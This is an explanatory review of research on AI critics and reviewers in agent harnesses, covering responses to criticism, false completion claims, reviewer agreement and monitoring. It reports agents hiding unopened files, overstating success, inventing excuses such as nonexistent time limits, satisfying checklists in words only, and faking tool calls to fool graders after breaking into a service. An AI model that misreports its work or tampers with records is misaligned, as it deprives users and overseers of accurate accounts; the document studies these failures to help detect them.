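Before each message from the user arrives, the agent privately lists the main claims that its work depends on. For each one it records the supporting evidence, such as a passing test, and its confidence from 0 to 1. When the message comes, the agent works out which claims it concerns and follows a rule:

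- If confidence is at least 0.5 and the complaint is vague, keep the work and ask which case failed.
- If confidence is at least 0.5 and the complaint is specific, check it, and revise only if the check reveals an error.
- If confidence is below 0.5 and the complaint is vague, ask a question before editing.
- If confidence is below 0.5 and the complaint is specific, fix that part and leave the rest alone.

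In one session, Gemini 3.8 Flash had written code for handling cookies that passed all 153 hidden tests. The user said the code didn't seem right and asked the agent to redo it. Without a record, the agent apologised, rewrote the code and broke three tests. It kept the code and asked what needed changing when it had a record, because it had already noted 95 per cent confidence and a passing test for the feature.

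The table shows results for agents that wrote the full record before every message. The first row shows the share of satisfied requirements that agents still judged satisfied after a vague complaint, and the other rows show the share of tasks or reports that passed at the end.

| Task | Models | Without record | With record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging finished patches | All five | 87.8% | 99.98% |
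| Defending or correcting reports | All five | 58% | 89% |
| Coding, mistaken complaints | 3.8 Flash | 55% | 70% |
| Coding, mistaken complaints | 3.6 Flash | 45% | 25% |
| Coding, valid and mistaken complaints | Four smaller models | 44% | 28% |
| Financial analysis, mostly valid hints | 3.8 Flash | 74% | 42% |
| Financial analysis, mostly valid hints | 4.0 Argon | 86% | 84% |

The method helped most with finished work that the agent had good reason to trust. In the test on reports, 75 of the 100 trials began with a sound draft and a mistaken complaint. Agents with a record spoiled 12 per cent of those drafts, compared with 55 per cent for agents without one. Agents with a record repaired 23 of the 25 flawed drafts, one fewer than agents without.

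In the financial tests, the smaller models often started with a wrong calculation, so protecting the first answer often preserved a mistake, even though more than 70 per cent of the replies contained a helpful hint. Similarly, a record written in the middle of a coding session can commit the agent to an unfinished draft. Bui also tried writing the record only when the agent's overall confidence was below 0.9. In the sessions with valid and mistaken complaints, this raised the pass rate from 28 to 36 per cent, still below the 44 per cent for agents with no record.

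Even on finished, tested patches, all four smaller models left more of the valid bug reports without an edit with the record than without it, though mistaken complaints also did less damage. With 3.8 Flash, the number of valid reports ignored rose from 4 of 24 to 10 of 26. These samples are small, and only 25 of the study's 85 main comparisons remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

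Bui attributes the benefit to timing. When agents wrote the record before reading the complaint, 89 per cent of the reports passed, compared with 65 per cent when they wrote the same record afterwards. But in a separate run on the same reports with the four smaller models, a one-sentence instruction in the prompt produced most of the improvement without any record. It told agents to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence. The average pass rate was 56 per cent with neither the instruction nor the record, 91 per cent with the instruction alone, and 95 per cent with the full method.

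Records can also preserve a bad criticism. One agent had met all six goals of a coding task and rightly resisted a vague complaint. In its next record, the agent cited that complaint as evidence that the code needed revision. When the user complained again, the agent rewrote the code, and the new version met only one of the six goals.

A harness could easily use the same method with a critic agent by having the author complete its record before the critic's report arrives. None of these studies tested that. A critic's report is usually more detailed than "redo it", which makes a real fault easier to check but may also make an invented one more convincing.

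### When to intervene and what evidence to require

How far a criticism should change the author's mind depends on how much more likely it is to appear when the work is wrong. By Bayes' rule, which Bui uses to motivate the method,

odds that the work is right after the criticism = odds before × P(criticism | right) / P(criticism | wrong).

An author who is 95 per cent sure that its work is correct puts the odds at 19 to 1. Suppose a critic says "this looks wrong" about 90 per cent of wrong work and 45 per cent of correct work. If the critic says it about this author's work, the odds fall to 9.5 to 1, and the author should still be 90 per cent sure. If the critic instead supplies an input that makes the program fail, and such inputs turn up 100 times as often for wrong programs as for correct ones, the author's confidence should fall to 16 per cent.

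A harness can apply this reasoning by passing on to the author only the findings that it has reproduced. This would lose some real faults that are hard to demonstrate. Suppose it lowers r from 0.2 to 0.15 but cuts d from 0.1 to 0.02. The break-even success rate then rises from 67 to 88 per cent. Strict evidence requirements matter most for strong authors, because the author who was right 80 per cent of the time now gains 1.4 points instead of losing 4, while an author who is right only 40 per cent of the time gains 8.2 points instead of 8.

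A critic of a report could quote a source passage that contradicts a claim, much as a critic of code can supply an input that makes it fail. Pantiukhin and colleagues propose that reviewers of climate analyses supply a link to the relevant documentation or a number they have computed, and that a separate agent settle disputes by running small experiments. They haven't yet built either safeguard. Critics can't supply a decisive check for some good criticisms, such as that a report has missed an important objection. An author can still investigate these criticisms without automatically acting on them.

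The harness should also keep the version from before the revision. If a test or a judge can compare the two versions, a bad revision doesn't have to replace good work. In Google's Co-Scientist, for example, revised hypotheses compete with the originals. This protects the work even when the author accepts a false criticism, but only to the extent that the test or judge can tell which version is better.

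Criticism usually works best once the agent has something complete to defend. Vasudev and colleagues found that interruptions in an agent's first two steps caused the spoiled attempts they recorded. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, forbidding interruptions before the sixth step did about as well as the best setting of their trained critic. On long tasks, however, waiting can let an early mistake waste hours of work. An early interruption is easier to justify if the critic can point to a concrete problem, such as a command that has deleted the wrong files, than if it only predicts that the attempt will fail.

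## Whether review reduces false claims of completion

An agent can use criticism well and still tell the user it has finished work it never did. A user who believes the job is complete has no reason to look for the missing part, so a false claim can do harm even when all the work the agent did is sound.

A reviewer could prevent a false claim by getting the agent to do the missing work, or by getting it to admit that the work is missing. Let u be the share of attempts that are incomplete, and m the share of incomplete attempts whose final reports hide the gap. The share of all attempts that end in a misleading report is then

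u × m.

An agent that does more of the work lowers u, and an agent that reports its gaps more honestly lowers m.

### Reviews of unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured both shares in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). One of the others involves vetting 240 files of mathematical proofs, and the other involves planning a software team's next round of work from 519 documents. The largest collection fills 76 per cent of the smallest context window among the main models, so the agents had room to read everything.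 The agents were also instructed to report how they had scoped the review.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if a line of text that occurs only in that file appeared in the output of one of the agent's tools. A file name or a command was not enough. The rule is lenient, because a single line counts for a whole file, even if a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) read it. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of unopened files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or claimed to have read everything.

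Twelve models made 1,140 runs in all. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of runs, and they misled the user in 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs. About 55 per cent of all runs therefore ended in a misleading report. The table shows six of the models, including GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The last three columns cover only incomplete runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
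|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok 4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim, but its reports usually omitted the files it had skipped. A critic that checks only for false statements would pass most of Grok's misleading reports, so a critic also has to check for omissions.

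These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Developing them this way may also have made the tasks harder for Anthropic's models than for others.

Each collection also contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success while it is failing. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of the defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 per cent, partly because many of them worked on the proofs, where defects were harder to find, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Of the 1,702 defects missed across all runs, 993 (58 per cent) were in runs where the agent hid the gap.

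### When the critic makes the false claim

A developer might give a critic any of these jobs except the planning task. A critic can therefore approve work that it has not read, which adds a second false claim to the author's.

Agents reported a defect 83 per cent of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their tool output, and only 2 per cent of the time otherwise. They reported about half of the defects overall, which implies that they had read the full evidence for about 60 per cent of them. If they had read all the evidence and still reported 83 per cent of the defects, they would have missed 17 per cent instead of about 50. This suggests that thorough reading could reduce false acceptance more than many changes of prompt or model, provided the unread defects were no harder to recognise than the others.

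Even a critic that reads the faulty passage may approve it. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a faulty proof contained in a single file. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, without noting the change, and so found nothing to report. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one on the page, but they haven't established this. A harness could require the critic to quote each step exactly before judging it, and a program could compare the quotation with the file.

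### Sharing the reading among subagents

One way to make an agent read more is to have it divide the files among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this on six Claude and GPT models in another 1,200 runs. In half of the runs, the main agent had to use subagents for substantial parts of the review, and in the other half it was not allowed to.

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
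|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with a file unopened (u) | 57.0% | 32.5% |
| Incomplete runs that misled the user (m) | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All runs that misled the user (u × m) | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage without improving honesty. The rise in m supports their conclusion about honesty. But users also benefit when agents leave no gap to hide, and the number of misleading reports fell by a third, from 276 to 183 out of 600.

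The number of reports that admitted a gap fell much further, from 66 to 12. Perhaps subagents finished the reviews in which the main agent would have admitted a gap. Or the main agent may not have known what its subagents had skipped and repeated their claims. Smyth and colleagues quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A harness that uses several critics has the same problem if one agent summarises their findings and nobody checks what each critic read.

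The experiment shows what happens when agents share the work, not when one of them reviews it. The subagents helped with the reading but had no instructions to check the final report for false claims.

### False claims in everyday coding

Ordinary coding sessions produce false claims too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between agents and developers who had agreed to share them. They took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions and checked its claims against the session record up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

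This category is broader than overclaiming because it includes mistakes such as a wrong explanation of a bug. For the classification, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch of the project |
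| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" because an older version had passed its health check |

The shares describe problems that users noticed, so hard-to-spot mistakes are probably more common than the table suggests. Many of the false claims came alongside real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes never reached where the user needed them. A critic that checked only the code and the tests would have found nothing wrong.

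Correcting such a problem took on average 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average.

### One researcher's attempts to stop overclaiming

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes a long effort to make agents finish their work and report it honestly. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large projects that were hard to check, often letting agents run unsupervised for long periods. He draws on this experience and gives rough estimates instead of measurements. He says that his kind of work probably makes unfinished work and dishonest reports more common.

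In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style of code that allows a task to be interrupted partway through. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the agent described keeping the old versions as a deliberate "additive approach" for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

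He tried a series of remedies, adding new ones as agents found ways around the old.

| Remedy | What it improved | What went wrong or what it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be thorough and not stop early | Little | The agent often ignored them |
| A checklist to complete before stopping | The agent finished somewhat more of the work | It skipped steps, or wrote problems down instead of fixing them |
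| A reviewer subagent, as part of the checklist | The agent finished more of the work again | It answered the reviewer with excuses, such as time limits that did not exist |
| Software that kept the agent running until it stated that it had completed the checklist | The agent followed the checklist more reliably | It sometimes made the statement when it wasn't true |
| A planning agent that split up the job, reviewed the results and assigned any missing work | Agents stayed focused and left less undone | The system needed another agent and more rounds of work |
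| Several attempts in parallel, with a reviewer to choose between them | It sometimes helped, and differences between attempts could reveal missing work | Each extra attempt took more computation |

The checklist, the reviewer subagent and the required statement all left the author to decide when it had finished. It could satisfy them in words without changing the work, just as the executor in *Precise but Uncoupled* could acknowledge a criticism without changing its answer. The planning agent took over the decision about whether the work was finished. If it found something missing, it could give the work to another agent whether or not the author admitted the gap.

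Without a thorough checklist, Opus 4.6 skipped parts of the task, but a very thorough one made the results worse overall because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Greenblatt settled on a shorter list, with separate reviews and new agents to do the missing work. His final system mostly solved the problem of unfinished work but was slower and produced bloated results. He estimates that, in the cases where problems were worst, remedies he had designed for them resolved about 80 per cent of one problem and 50 per cent of a related one. He doubts that a general-purpose system would do as well.

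### Why reviewers missed false claims

Separate reviewers gave Greenblatt a reasonable picture of straightforward work, but he found four limits. An agent that starts its own reviewer may give it instructions that produce a softer review. Reviewers may believe a misleading write-up, occasionally even after being told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved, and they are much more likely to miss cheating if their instructions don't mention it. Their ratings can also be a poor guide to real progress, partly because attempts that cheat and exaggerate look better than honest ones.

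The harness can avoid the softer reviews by starting the reviewer itself, with instructions that the author can't change. Misleading ratings are harder to avoid, and they are especially dangerous when attempts compete, because the judge may choose the attempt that cheated. Greenblatt once had a model merge the results of several parallel attempts, one of which had cheated to get a better score. The model described the attempts without clearly mentioning the cheating, so he wasted time combining and improving them. When he asked about cheating, it identified the problem immediately.

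Repeated review can also make a later review less reliable. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project if the agents had used earlier periodic reviews to decide what to work on. His explanation is that the project had become partly tailored to the earlier reviews, even though the later reviewer followed a different procedure. If that is right, developers should keep some checks that the agents never see while working.

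### Does it help to ask?

In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong, an employee of an AI developer did not dispute Greenblatt's observations but thought he had given too little weight to some good news. In this person's view, current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but he was less sure that they don't strategically cover them up.

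If models do admit gaps so readily, the simplest review is to ask the agent whether it completed every instruction. OverclaimBench doesn't test this, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately asked no further questions after the final report. Another reply suggests that asking may not be enough. It quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude's help. Schwartz kept asking Claude to look for mistakes until it found no more. He then discovered that it had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot and smoothed the curve to make it look better. An agent can check its record to see whether it did every step, but to look for mistakes it has to judge its work again, with the same blind spots as before.

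Other users described false claims that a harness could check without asking the agent. One reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then said the test had already been failing, almost always without checking. Running the test on the earlier version of the code would show whether it had been.

Just as an author may claim to have finished in order to look successful, a critic may report something for the same reason. Someone who runs a security company wrote that when its AI reviewers can't find a real vulnerability, they tend to report accurate but harmless facts about the code as problems.

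Ronny Fernandez, whose notice recommended the essay to LessWrong's readers, summarised a common explanation for such behaviour. Training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart. If it can't, both earn the same reward, and apparent success usually takes less work. The author model that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only for a critic's approval also learned to produce apparent rather than real success.

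### Newer models

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or would at least stop being among the main obstacles to using agents. He gave about a 45 per cent chance that they would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks that push future models as close to their limits as his tasks pushed Opus 4.6. He thought similar problems would very likely persist in work that even experts find hard to judge.

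More recently, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for the model (the developer's report on its abilities and risks), concludes that honesty improved, especially in work by agents. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model summarised a ready-made record of a coding session that contained failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that had not passed. It left failures out only 3.7 per cent of the time.

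Claude Opus 5, a later model, hid what it had skipped in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The two results may be compatible, because the tests measure different kinds of disclosure. A failed test appears in the record. An unopened file leaves no trace there, so to report it the agent has to compare its work with the user's request. A developer that measures only the disclosure of visible failures could therefore see great progress while agents still hide the work they skipped.

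Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", though old ones could persist. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic now scores false completion claims in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding sessions.

OpenAI had already tried to train its models not to make false claims of completion. It blamed such claims by o3, an earlier model, on graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Impossible tasks teach a model to admit that it couldn't do something, which may not carry over to admitting that it left out work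 it could have done.

Greenblatt's forecast has until April 2027 to come true, and OverclaimBench uses different tasks from his, so it doesn't test the forecast. Still, the newer models' results suggest that users can't yet rely on training to remove the problem.

### Reading the report or checking the record

A critic that reads only the final report has little chance of telling true claims of completion from false ones. In OverclaimBench, 366 runs opened every file, and 409 others falsely claimed a full review. Even if all 366 complete runs also claimed a full review, only 47 per cent of those claims would be true (366/775), however carefully the critic read them.

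A critic that checks the record can do much better, and for some claims it doesn't need to be a model. A program can compare the files the user listed with those in the agent's tool output. The harness can then send the agent back to the unopened files, which lowers u. It can also attach the list of unopened files to the report, so the user sees the gap even if the agent doesn't mention it. The same program can check which files the critic opened before anyone relies on the critic's approval.

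If this check counts only the files opened, an agent could pass it by opening one line of each. Among the OverclaimBench runs that opened every file, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines. The program should therefore count lines as well as files, though even a count confirming that every line reached the agent would not show that the agent examined the text properly.

Claims such as "this fixes the crash" need interpretation, so a program can't check them by counting. For these, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the record, and looks for the kinds of problems they had found in the withdrawn claims. For comparison, they gave the same model the same report and record and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

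| Result on 2,356 claims | Simple question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 60% | 87% |
| Alarms that were right | 79% | 91% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 4% | 2% |
| Unflagged claims that were unfaithful | 10% | 3% |

These rates imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful before review. Even the simple question halved that share among the claims that passed, and FaithDetector cut it by more than four fifths. In one case, an agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but the user had to press a button to load more items. FaithDetector caught the difference and the simple question did not. This agrees with Greenblatt's experience that reviewers do better when they know what to look for.

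Both methods had access to the record, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the record helped. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. A critic trained or instructed to demand proof of everything can also raise false alarms. FaithDetector, for example, rejected an agent's claim that an installation had created a file. That kind of installation normally creates the file, but the agent had not checked for it afterwards.

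The record may not show whether the work achieved its purpose. When the agent sent its changes to the wrong branch, the record still showed a successful upload. A harness should therefore also check the outcome, in this case the contents of the branch the user cared about.

Giving the critic the whole record also shows it the author's reasoning, which a fresh context is meant to keep out. A harness could instead pass on the commands and their results without the author's commentary, and let the critic run its own checks.

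The harness has to keep the record where the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, conducted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The agents expected a grader to read their records and had been testing ways to tamper with them.

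None of these studies measures how a separate reviewer changes the rate of false completion claims. FaithDetector judged finished reports, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether agents would claim less if they received its findings before reporting. A direct test would randomly assign the same agents and tasks to no reviewer, a reviewer that reads the report, or a reviewer that checks the record. Researchers would measure what share of all attempts produced misleading reports and how much of the work the agents finished. They would also need to count true claims that the agents withdrew, because an agent can avoid false claims by writing a report so cautious that the user can't tell what it did.

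## Whether agreement among reviewers shows that work is correct

A developer who doubts one reviewer can add others and accept the work only when they all approve it. The more often these reviewers would all approve incorrect work, the weaker their approval is as evidence that the work is correct.

The critic from the earlier examples accepts 90 per cent of right work and 30 per cent of wrong work. If an author is right 40 per cent of the time, one approval raises the chance that the work is right to 67 per cent. If three such critics made independent mistakes, all three would approve 73 per cent of right work (0.9³) and 2.7 per cent of wrong work (0.3³), so unanimous approval would raise the chance to 95 per cent. But if 20 per cent of the wrong attempts had faults that none of the three could see, all three would approve about 20 per cent of wrong work. Unanimous approval would then raise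 the chance to only 71 per cent, four points more than a single approval.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for majority votes. Let p be the accuracy of a single judge and ρ the correlation between two judges' being right, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always right or wrong together). The chance q that a judge is right varies from item to item, following a beta distribution with parameters

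α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1.

If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, a majority of five judges is right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for five independent judges. Adding more correlated judges would not raise the majority's accuracy above about 83 per cent.

Researchers call agreement on a wrong conclusion false consensus, and Qiu and Gill name it as a risk of Adversarial Review.

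### A month of trying to refute findings

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the fullest account of false consensus in practice. Agarwal spent 31 days using AI agents to look for defects in security software, compilers and the official standard for the C++ programming language. Maintainers of such software already receive many plausible but false reports from AI users. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program, closed their reward scheme for bug reports after the share they could confirm fell below 5 per cent. Agarwal therefore wanted to reject false findings before anyone outside the project saw them.

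In this study, reviewers judge claims that a defect exists, so a false acceptance means accepting a defect that isn't there. At least three agents search for defects in parallel, each with its own part of the software and its own background material. Each agent must explain why its finding might be wrong. The finding then goes to advocates, who argue that the defect is real, and refuters, who try to prove that it isn't.

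| Stage | Who or what examines the finding | What the reviewers receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | One advocate and two refuters | The refuters see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning |
| B | Two advocates and three refuters, one of them a stronger model | One advocate and one refuter get a full summary of the case so far, one of each starts cold, and the stronger refuter gets a partial summary |
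| C | An executable check, then refuters who challenge the claimed severity | The result of running the software |
| D | At least one critic from a different model family | A short summary and the places in the code to start reading |

A finding passes stage A only if the advocate makes a plausible case and neither refuter can point to code that disproves it. Stage B varies the amount of context as a compromise, because a reviewer that has read the whole case knows more, but the case can anchor its judgment. Agarwal gives more weight to disagreement from an agent that starts without context than to agreement among agents that have read the same summary. If the critic in stage D refutes only part of a finding, the finding goes back to an earlier stage.

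The procedure rejected about 135 of 171 candidate findings (79 per cent). Agarwal developed it during the month, adding rules after each failure, and later assigned the earlier rejections to stages. In the two projects that used the settled version, it rejected 25 of 30 candidates (83 per cent).

Most rejections came early. Agarwal estimates that stage A rejected 63 per cent of candidates and stage B rejected 42 per cent of the rest. These figures are only rough, because some projects ran several waves of searching, which makes the combined counts inconsistent. The estimates would leave about 37 candidates after stage B, but 36 survived all four stages, and Agarwal credits stage D alone with about five rejections.

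Stage D made about 3 per cent of all rejections, but the earlier stages had passed the findings it rejected. In one project, Stage D's critic, OpenAI's Codex, also found errors in 3 of 19 proposed repairs that Claude agents had approved, and 3 bugs they had missed.

Outsiders accepted many of the findings that survived review. Four became officially registered security flaws, and the C++ committee accepted a correction to its standard. This acceptance is better evidence that the reviewers were good than a high rejection rate, which isn't enough by itself. But nobody systematically checked the rejected findings, so the number of real defects the procedure discarded is unknown.

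Agarwal's study also can't show which stage mattered. Agarwal worked alone, chose the targets, and never removed a stage to see what would change. One project with about 15 agents produced two registered flaws, while another with more than 80 produced none, and the choice of target could explain the difference. Agarwal supports the use of fresh contexts by citing Song's original result, which is no longer statistically significant.

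### Two unanimous mistakes

Agarwal's reviewers were unanimously wrong in both directions.

| | A flaw that did not exist | A flaw that was real |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Ten dedicated reviewers all endorsed it | The reviewers all rejected it |
| Shared mistake | They assumed that a fact about the ordinary case also held in the case that mattered | They assumed that nobody could trigger the flaw in practice |
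| What exposed the mistake | An agent with a fresh context ran the program on three test cases | A person overruled the reviewers, and an agent with a different task found a practical trigger |

The false endorsement led Agarwal to make the executable check compulsory. The false rejection is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the procedure today, because it happened in one of the two projects that followed the settled version. The executable check can stop a false finding, but a real finding that the refuters reject in stage A or B never reaches that check. Agarwal suggests adding an agent to argue for a finding after every unanimous rejection, but hasn't tested the idea.

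A different critic can sometimes catch a mistake that other reviewers share, even without running anything. In another project, three agents misread the same specification in the same way. A refuter that used a stronger model and started with a fresh context noticed the mistake, though the study can't show how much each difference helped.

Running a program does not always settle whether a finding is correct, either. One of Agarwal's tests seemed to confirm a flaw, but it had detected traces of its own activity, not a fault in the software. No program could decide whether a passage in the C++ standard was wrong, because the standard is a text. Several agents from one family agreed that a passage was defective, but the committee had written it that way on purpose. The only record of that decision was a list of changes between two versions of a proposal. A reviewer who found the list could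 correct the others as decisively as a test could.

### Agreeable judges and the minority veto

Agarwal's refuters were told to attack, but judges without such instructions tend to approve. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs written by secondary-school students. The same 14 models had written the feedback, which might explain a mistake or suggest a repair, and human experts had labelled the feedback from six of them valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 92.5 per cent of the time.

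A majority vote among the 14 judges helped somewhat. With the worst single judge, estimates of the share of a model's feedback that was valid were off by up to 17.6 percentage points. The vote reduced this largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after Jain and colleagues recovered most of the missing verdicts. But the majority still approved most of the invalid feedback, so the researchers tried a minority veto, which let any four judges reject an item. The veto raised the share of invalid feedback rejected from 19.2 to 30.9 per cent, while the judges still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback.

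In a batch of 1,000 items, about 75 would be invalid. The majority would catch 14 of them. The veto would catch 23 and miss 52, and it would also reject about 42 valid items, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest of the 14 judges, would catch 40 invalid items on its own but reject about 150 valid ones. The veto is therefore a modest improvement on the majority, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold for the veto. The judges were models from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may approve invalid items less often.

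Human labels can also correct for the judges' bias. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of valid work and a share f of invalid work. If a share g of all the work is valid, the judge will accept a share

P = ga + (1 − g)f, so g = (P − f) / (a − f).

If a judge accepts 96 per cent of correct work (a = 0.96) and 75 per cent of incorrect work (f = 0.75), and it accepts 94 per cent of an author's work, then about 90 per cent of that author's work is correct. Jain and colleagues estimated these rates for all the judges and authors together, using experts' labels for five of the authors. Their largest error in estimating an author's accuracy was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto. The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every author, but the evidence on model families makes this doubtful. It also estimates only the share of work that is wrong, so the user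 still doesn't know which pieces to reject.

### Consensus as a substitute for verification

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether any way of counting opinions can replace an outside check. They asked five open models from three families yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events after the models' training, and collected 25 answers per model. They tried five ways of combining the answers, including a majority vote and votes weighted by the models' stated confidence. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

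A majority vote favours the most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. On the factual questions, gpt-oss-20b was right 74 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among its answers was right 80 per cent of the time. On the expert questions, gpt-oss-120b was right only 12 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among its answers 9 per cent. The tests used only 100 factual questions and 35 expert ones, so neither difference is reliable by itself. The expert questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be difficult for language models, so ordinary work should contain fewer questions that models usually get wrong.

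One of the five methods is designed to find the correct answer when most people are wrong. Suppose that 80 per cent of a group think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 20 per cent know that it is Harrisburg. Those who say Philadelphia expect 95 per cent of the group to agree with them. Those who say Harrisburg expect 80 per cent to say Philadelphia, because they know the mistake is common. On average, the group predicts that 92 per cent will say Philadelphia and 8 per cent Harrisburg. The method selects Harrisburg because its actual share, 20 per cent, is higher than predicted.

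The method works only if a minority knows the answer and also knows that the others don't. Such a minority was rare among the models. On the expert questions, the opposite of the method's recommendation was right 80 per cent of the time, and on the other question sets it was no better than chance.

Some pairs of models also made similar choices when there was no right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, and found correlations of up to 0.35 between models' choices. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so the models must also have similar habits of choosing.

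Models were better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was true. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues propose using these predictions to flag questions on which the models may share a mistake, then checking those questions by searching for a source, running a tool or asking a person. But models also agree on easy questions they get right, so a harness that flagged every case of strong agreement might have to check nearly everything.

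These models voted without looking for specific faults, so the results aren't evidence against a critic that supports its verdict with a failing input or a contradicting source.

### Proofs that only experts could judge

Some work has no test to run, so the user has to rely on experts. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language and checks them with a built-in critic. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran it on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The critic passed 212 answers, which human mathematicians then graded.

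| Experts' verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Unclear, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Of the 200 answers with a clear grade, 68.5 per cent were flawed even though the critic had approved them. The critic may still have been a good filter. It spared the experts from reading 488 answers. If it rejected no correct answers, it also raised the share that were technically correct from 9 per cent (63 of 700) to about 30 per cent (63 of 212). But nobody graded the rejected answers, so the real improvement may be smaller.

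The 50 correct answers to the wrong problem would have passed many other kinds of review too. A program that checks formal proofs can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one Erdős intended. Most of these mistakes came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. In one case, the database had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but outside experts realised that Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

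Further checking found solutions already in the literature for nine of the 13 good answers, leaving four that seemed new. Feng and colleagues had at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number kept falling as they consulted more experts. They spent longer finding earlier solutions and working out what each problem meant than checking the mathematics.

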